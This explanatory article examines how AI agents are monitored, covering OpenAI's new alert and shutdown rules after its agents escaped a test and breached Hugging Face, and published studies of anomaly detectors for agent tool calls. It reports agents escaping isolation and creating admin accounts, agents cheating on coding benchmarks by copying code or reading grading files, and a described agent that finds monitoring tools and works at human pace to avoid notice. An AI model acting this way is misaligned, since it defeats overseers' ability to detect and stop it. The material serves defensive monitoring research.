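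Under its new alarm rules, OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after a monitor finds something concerning. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and that person may end the experiment. Staff who are paged are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In August, OpenAI was still working on software to end a test automatically when nobody answers a page. It eventually wants severe problems to trigger a shutdown without human involvement.

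The most important change is that a severe alert should now stop a test unless someone can show that the alert is wrong. In June the test continued because nobody saw enough reason to stop it. But the new rule depends on what counts as a false positive. The responders on 27 June found a real port sweep from a known test, and a tired engineer could still call that a false positive. It would be safer to require staff to show that the behaviour was within the limits of the test.

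OpenAI is also defining which behaviours require escalation, including unauthorised coordination between agents, and who may approve a restart. These rules address the sighting in May and the quick return to testing in July. IANS's experts similarly recommend setting thresholds and responses in advance and comparing behaviour across separate agent runs.

In November, OpenAI introduced a central system for stopping research jobs. It halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, according to OpenAI's *Control Room*. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, says each job has an identifier, and the software running the model checks whether the job may continue before producing more output. A monitoring system can send the stop request itself. If the central system fails, the software refuses all requests for output.

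If staff use all the time they have, a severe problem could continue for about an hour after a monitor finds it. That is much less than on 19 July, when the response alone took five and a half hours. Stopping the model's output doesn't remove what the agents have left behind, such as the 22 administrator accounts, so responders still have to revoke credentials and search for other traces.

The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that one part of this monitoring, which checks the model's activations at every token, uses about 20% extra computing power. OpenAI now requires it for its most capable training runs.

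### Would the new monitoring have prevented the break-in?

In August, OpenAI estimated that its current reasoning monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. By October it had replayed the recorded activity through an expanded system. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that in the replay, the alert came about 30 minutes after the agents' escape and more than 30 hours before the breach. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system uses probes to look for patterns in the model's activations, other models then review its reasoning and tool use, and investigating agents can read the whole transcript before the system alerts a person.

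Both figures are judgements in hindsight. While reviewing the incident, OpenAI improved its monitors' ability to recognise the kinds of behaviour involved. If the system it replayed included those improvements, the result is like testing a threshold on the same days used to choose it. A different kind of attack could take longer to detect.

The 30-hour figure also depends on when the escape began. The agents first reached the internet about 76 hours before data left Hugging Face, so OpenAI was probably counting from a later escape, on 9 or 10 July. That may be reasonable, but it doesn't show whether the monitors would have noticed the earlier access.

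Neither figure comes with a false-alarm rate. According to METR, OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests. If it launched 20,000 and the system raised a false alarm on about 1% of them, staff would get 200 false pages, each with a 30-minute deadline. They might then explain away a real one, as they did in June.

A case from September is stronger evidence, because nobody knew in advance what to look for. A model in training reached the live internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, while the run was still going. This is only one success, though, and OpenAI can't count the escapes its monitors have missed.

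## How well does anomaly scoring find harmful behaviour?

Researchers can't calculate a detection rate from incidents like OpenAI's, because they can't count the cases the monitors missed. They instead test detectors on agent runs in which they already know what went wrong. The published results range from nearly perfect to barely better than chance, though the most impressive result is among the least informative.

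### MI9 and its 99.81%

Wang and colleagues developed MI9 at the bank Barclays. Its parts all read from a shared log that sorts events into three kinds:

- *Cognitive* events are changes in the agent's thinking, such as starting a plan, setting a goal or reading from memory.
- *Action* events affect the outside world, such as calling a tool or requesting access.
- *Coordination* events involve others, such as messaging another agent, starting a subagent or asking a person for help.

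Each entry also includes the agent's identity and risk tier. The operator sets the tier by scoring 12 of the agent's abilities from 0 to 3, including creating its own goals and remembering earlier sessions.

MI9 keeps a separate baseline for each goal, recording how often events, tools and sequences usually occur. It compares recent behaviour with the baseline for the current goal, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence for categories and the Mann–Whitney U test for measurements such as response time. The Mann–Whitney test ranks the old and new values together and checks whether the new ones rank higher or lower than chance would explain, so it doesn't assume that the values follow a bell curve. A deviation adds to the agent's risk and can lead to stricter control, but it doesn't count as a violation.

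There are four levels of control:

1. **Monitoring:** the agent keeps working, but MI9 records more and people check its high-risk decisions.
2. **Planning intervention:** the agent may finish its current task, but can't make new plans or change its goals until someone has reviewed it.
3. **Tool restriction:** the agent loses some tools or gets read-only versions.
4. **Isolation:** the agent continues with simulated tools.

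The invoice agent's ladder has no equivalent of the second level. Adding one would be useful, because the agent could still mark an invoice as paid after paying it. In an example for a trading agent, monitoring starts when the agent is more than 2 standard deviations from its strategy, restriction when it trades something it isn't authorised to trade, and isolation when a position exceeds 150% of its limit. An anomaly score triggers monitoring, but the two stricter controls depend on fixed limits.

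Wang and colleagues compared MI9 with two alternatives on 1,033 synthetic scenarios. Each combined a logging tool (OpenTelemetry or LangSmith) with software that enforces written policies.

| Result | MI9 | OpenTelemetry | LangSmith |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations detected | 99.81% | 93.98% | 68.52% |
| False alarms as a share of detections | 0.0121% | 0.0242% | 0% |
| Violations with an earlier warning sign | 67% | 34% | 11% |
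| Attempted violations blocked | 58% | 12% | 2% |

These figures are weak evidence of how MI9 would perform in use. Two language models ran the test: Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the scenarios and scored the results, and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the governance logs. The test therefore seems to measure what a language model expects each framework to detect, which may differ from what working software would detect in a real agent. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that MI9 still needs testing in live use.

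The design of the comparison also favoured MI9, so its win is unsurprising. The scenarios used MI9's own three kinds of events, but the alternatives didn't receive the cognitive events, where the paper says most violations begin.

MI9 defines "false positive rate" as the number of false alarms divided by the number of detections. The usual definition divides by the number of harmless cases instead. The detector in the earlier base-rate example has a false positive rate of 1% by the usual definition and about 99% by MI9's.

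MI9 scores well on its own definition partly because attacks were so common in the test, appearing in 671 of the 1,033 scenarios. The other 362 scenarios are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate in the usual sense. Even if none of them had produced a false alarm, the true rate could be as high as 0.8%, or about 800 false alarms a day for the company with 100,000 daily sessions. LangSmith detected more than two thirds of the violations with no false alarms, although Wang and colleagues suggest that it had none because it detected so few violations.

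MI9 blocked only 57.8% of attempted violations, so about 42% went ahead even though it detected nearly all of them. For an agent that makes payments, the blocking rate matters more than the 99.81% detection rate. The paper's text also slightly misstates MI9's lead over OpenTelemetry, giving it as 5.55 percentage points, while its table gives 5.83.

The biggest gap for anomaly scoring is that the paper reports no separate result for MI9's drift detector. MI9 also checks permissions and enforces rules about the order of actions, such as requiring a manager to approve a bank transfer within 60 seconds, and those checks could account for most of the detections.

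### Tests on recorded agent runs

*Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026) tested a behavioural baseline by itself. Shavit, who works for the security vendor Silverfort, joined recorded runs from AgentDojo, an agent benchmark, into long sessions for 12 imaginary users. Each user had a typical mix of tasks and typical timing, and 24 normal sessions provided the baseline. The detector used the tools, arguments and timing of the last 20 calls to calculate a Mahalanobis distance.

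The test included three kinds of trouble: another person took over the session, the user's behaviour gradually changed, or a hidden instruction hijacked the agent for one or two tasks. Shavit also tested a check that uses no history. Before each task, a language model reads the user's request and lists the tools and arguments the task should need. Ordinary code then compares every tool call with this list.

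In *TraceAegis*, Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) derived rules from an agent's normal runs. Their software learns the order in which the agent uses its tools, and a language model summarises the conditions for each sequence, for example that patients with knee pain are sent to orthopaedics. They tested it on simulated clinic and purchasing agents, with 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal runs of each.

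Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, trained classifiers on labelled attacks. These classifiers help show which signals are informative, although they aren't anomaly detectors. The RAS-Eval dataset had 605 normal and 3,797 attacked sessions, and the ATBench dataset had about 500 of each.

| Study and problem | What the detector used | Harmful cases caught | Harmless cases flagged |
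|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit, takeover | The user's past behaviour | 24% | 5% |
| Shavit, gradual change | The user's past behaviour | 13% | 5% |
| Shavit, hijacking | The user's past behaviour | 7% | 5% |
| Shavit, hijacking | A plan for the task | 76% | 5% |
| Liu and colleagues, clinic | Rules learned from normal runs | 96% | About 3% |
| Liu and colleagues, purchasing | Rules learned from normal runs | 93% | About 7% |
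| Zavrak, RAS-Eval | Labelled attacks and the text of calls | 93% | 7% |
| Zavrak, ATBench | Labelled attacks and the text of calls | 64% | 27% |

(Shavit counted individual calls, while the others counted whole runs or sessions. The false-alarm figures for Liu and colleagues follow from the precision and accuracy they report with the model DeepSeek-V3.)

Someone who flagged 5% of calls at random would catch 5% of the harmful ones. Shavit's baseline caught nearly five times as many takeovers as random flagging would, but hardly more hijacks. This makes sense because a hijack lasting a few calls makes up only a small part of a window of 20. Flagging 5% of the invoice agent's 6,000 daily calls would also produce about 300 false alarms a day.

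The plan check had the opposite strengths. It caught only 5% of takeovers and 5% of gradual changes, no better than chance, because an intruder's requests produce a new plan that the intruder's calls then fit. An operator could use both methods but should keep them separate, because when Shavit added the plan check's past verdicts to the baseline's signals, the share of takeovers detected fell from 24% to 20%.

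The strictest version of the plan check also wrongly flagged at least one call in 40% of harmless tasks. Shavit's recordings came from a 2024 version of GPT-4o, which followed hidden instructions fairly often. In a small trial with GPT-5.2, the agent ignored such instructions in all 20 runs.

The results from Liu and colleagues are much better, probably in part because their agents followed short, fixed workflows. Even so, the company with 100,000 sessions a day, ten of them harmful, would get about 3,300 false alarms a day if the method flagged about 3% of harmless runs. The method's accuracy also depends on which language model checks the conditions. With the smaller Gemma 3, it caught all 150 purchasing runs whose steps followed an unfamiliar or malicious sequence, but only 64 of the 150 in which the sequence was familiar and the content was wrong. In a separate test at a technology company,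 the method caught 132 of 140 planted anomalies, but Liu and colleagues give no false-alarm rate for that test.

*Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories* (2025) reports similarly high scores of 96% and 89% on two sets of agent records, for a method that learns a boundary around normal runs. But the method was tested on malfunctions, such as an agent choosing an irrelevant tool. These change the visible course of a run, while a deliberate theft may leave it unchanged.

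The choice of signal greatly affected how well Zavrak's classifiers detected attacks. The AUROC was 0.64 with only tool names, response lengths and a numerical fingerprint of the arguments, and 0.975 with the text of the arguments and results. The text helped because most of the attacks changed the content of calls but not the choice of tools, so counting tool calls would miss them. Even a classifier that used the text caught just 37% of attacks that altered only a call's input.

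The weaker classifier's AUROC rose from 0.64 to 0.90 when the same tasks appeared in both training and testing, because it had learned to recognise the tasks. An operator who tests a detector should therefore hold out whole types of task as well as whole days. Zavrak's better results may also be somewhat inflated, since the attacked RAS-Eval sessions all came from one model and the normal ones came from eight. The classifiers could have learned that model's writing style.

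### Should operators look for known attacks instead?

In 2010, Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson argued that most unusual activity on a network is harmless, and that machine learning is better at recognising activity similar to its training data than at finding something new. On this view, security teams should spend their time describing known attacks. In Snowflake's review, 92% of the flagged agent sessions were authorised work, which suggests that most unusual activity by AI agents is harmless too.

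Leong (2026), in *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, found the same problem with a detector that looked for a memory lookup followed by a message. This sequence occurs when an agent retrieves an instruction that an attacker planted in its memory, then sends data to the attacker. Ordinary agents also do this routinely, for example when they look up a colleague's address before writing. In tests with 13 models, the detector flagged between 24.7% and 57.6% of harmless sessions, depending on the model. If 1% of sessions were attacks, at most 3.85% of its alarms would be correct.

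Leong tried to fix this by also checking for unfamiliar recipients. That check flagged all 129 legitimate emails to people outside the organisation, and combining the two checks still flagged 45% of them. Leong has withdrawn the recommendation to use the detector as a first filter. The case also counts against hand-written patterns. The sequence does occur in these attacks, but a pattern is useful only if it is also rare in legitimate work.

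The fixed rules in *AgentSpy* come closer to this. They check requests to the operating system for prohibited acts, such as reading a private key. In the test, they caught four of the five categories of attack and raised no alarms in 50 harmless runs. However, 50 runs can only show that the false-alarm rate is below about 6%.

For *Signals in the Noise* (2026), Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues interviewed 14 experts about detecting AI systems that have escaped human control. An AI safety researcher considered anomaly detection the best available way to find threats nobody has seen before, and the interviews on behaviour generally supported this. But a security engineer, describing years of attempts to flag anomalous servers and browsers, said "we never really succeeded at that". Patterns written by people had worked better.

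These views are compatible because one concerns new threats and the other concerns everyday experience, which consists mostly of old threats. Both are opinions, and Bollinger and colleagues know of no confirmed fully autonomous AI attack on which to test them. An operator should certainly write rules for the attacks it knows about, but it is harder to decide how much to spend on detecting the others.

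A third option is to give the monitor a description of the agent's purpose. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) compared monitors that scored how malicious completed runs were. A monitor given only the run had an AUROC of about 0.84, and one also given a profile of the agent's purpose, permitted workflows and limits reached 0.949. This supports MI9's idea of judging behaviour against a goal, although the profile describes what the agent should do, while MI9's baselines describe what it usually does.

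It is hard to measure how well detectors work partly because people disagree about what counts as anomalous. For *OpenClawBench* (2026), a collection of 31,264 agent runs, two people independently judged 300 runs and agreed on 278, or 92.7%. Because most runs were normal, they would have agreed on about 81% by chance. They disagreed on 22 runs, nearly as many as the 25 that the benchmark finally labelled anomalous. With labels this uncertain, a small difference in measured performance between two detectors may mean very little.

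### Using the score to decide what to read

The objection is much weaker if a high score only sends an action to a reader. The score then only needs to find problems faster than random sampling does, without proving that anything is wrong.

*Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) describes a tool that compares groups of runs, such as different models doing the same tasks or one model doing different tasks. A language model summarises each action in general terms, such as "run the test suite", so that similar actions in different projects appear close together on a map. The tool then looks for areas where one group has many more actions than the others, and suggests an order in which a person could read those actions.

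The tool was tested on three sets of coding runs in which agents had cheated. A reviewer who checked actions in the tool's order reached the first confirmed case within four actions on average. Random sampling took about 6, 29 and 91 actions for the three sets, so the tool reduced the number of actions to review by a factor of 6 to 23.

In one set, Zhong and colleagues found a previously unreported flaw. Agents were supposed to rewrite missing code, but some copied the original, which was still in the project's history. After the benchmark's maintainers fixed the flaw, the MiniMax-M2.5 model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%.

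A check for known patterns could easily have missed this kind of cheating. When Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 a similar action from another benchmark, it called reading the history "a routine investigation step". It recognised the problem only after receiving a report of it, which in effect told it what to look for. The harmful action was an ordinary command, but one group of agents used it far more often than the others.

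Once a reviewer has found a new kind of misbehaviour, the operator can add it to the list of known patterns, but this change needs testing too. Zhong and colleagues gave several monitoring models six examples of cheating that the tool had found. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, GPT-4.1's detection rate rose from 36% to 44%, but the stronger GPT-5.4-mini's fell from 86% to 58%, perhaps because the examples made its search too narrow.

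The tool also needs a good comparison, because cheating doesn't stand out if every group cheats equally often. A single bad run may also be too rare to form a visible cluster. The invoice company could compare this month's agents with last month's, or compare agents running on different models. Someone would still have to read the top-ranked results, and a review after the fact would be too late to stop a payment.

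### Harm that looks normal

Closer reading helps only if the score ranks the harmful action highly, and some harm hardly affects the score. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) points out that when an agent leaves out a step, the rest of the run looks like ordinary text and ordinary tool use. If the invoice agent skips its check of the bank details, the task takes 11 calls instead of 12 and scores −0.3. Skipping the check on every invoice would cause an immediately obvious drop in the daily average number of calls per invoice, but skipping it on one invoice in 100 lowers that average by only 0.01 calls, which is too little to notice.

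Successful results can hide bad behaviour too. *AgentSpy* looked at tasks on which an agent had passed the tests in all three of its runs. In 7% of these cases, the agent had read the files used for grading.

A capable system could also look normal on purpose. Bollinger and colleagues describe an agent that first finds out which monitoring tools are present, then works only with approved software and at a human pace. The experts they interviewed thought timing was the easiest signal to fake. They considered an agent's output a more reliable signal, because they expected an autonomous system to do far more than its task required, such as disguising an entire codebase when changing one function would have been enough. But an agent that knew about this signal could do less. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that AI systems are becoming harder to monitor.

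The overlap between the scores of harmful and normal tasks limits detection, whatever the threshold. If both kinds of task produce the same distribution of signals, every threshold flags the same share of each. If harmful tasks score slightly higher, the detector does only slightly better than chance. For example, if the scores form two equally wide bell curves with means 0.2 standard deviations apart, the detection rate exceeds the false-alarm rate by at most 8 percentage points.

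Adding up scores over time makes harmful behaviour easier to detect, but an agent can counter this by acting more slowly. Suppose the invoice agent normally sends out 40 kilobytes an hour, with a standard deviation of 10, and begins to steal an extra 2 kilobytes an hour. An hourly CUSUM with the usual settings would take about 200 hours to raise an alarm. By then the agent would have stolen 400 kilobytes, enough for the bank details of about 4,000 suppliers at 100 bytes each. Staff might well dismiss the alarm, because the same CUSUM also gives a false one every 930 hours.

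Anomaly scoring does at least slow the theft down. Stealing all 400 kilobytes in one hour would score 40 and raise an alarm at once, whereas the slow theft takes more than eight days, during which an audit or another check might discover it. Scoring can't slow down a harmful act that takes only one step. The forged invoice still scores 0 on tool calls, but a phone call to the real supplier before the first payment to a new account would stop it.
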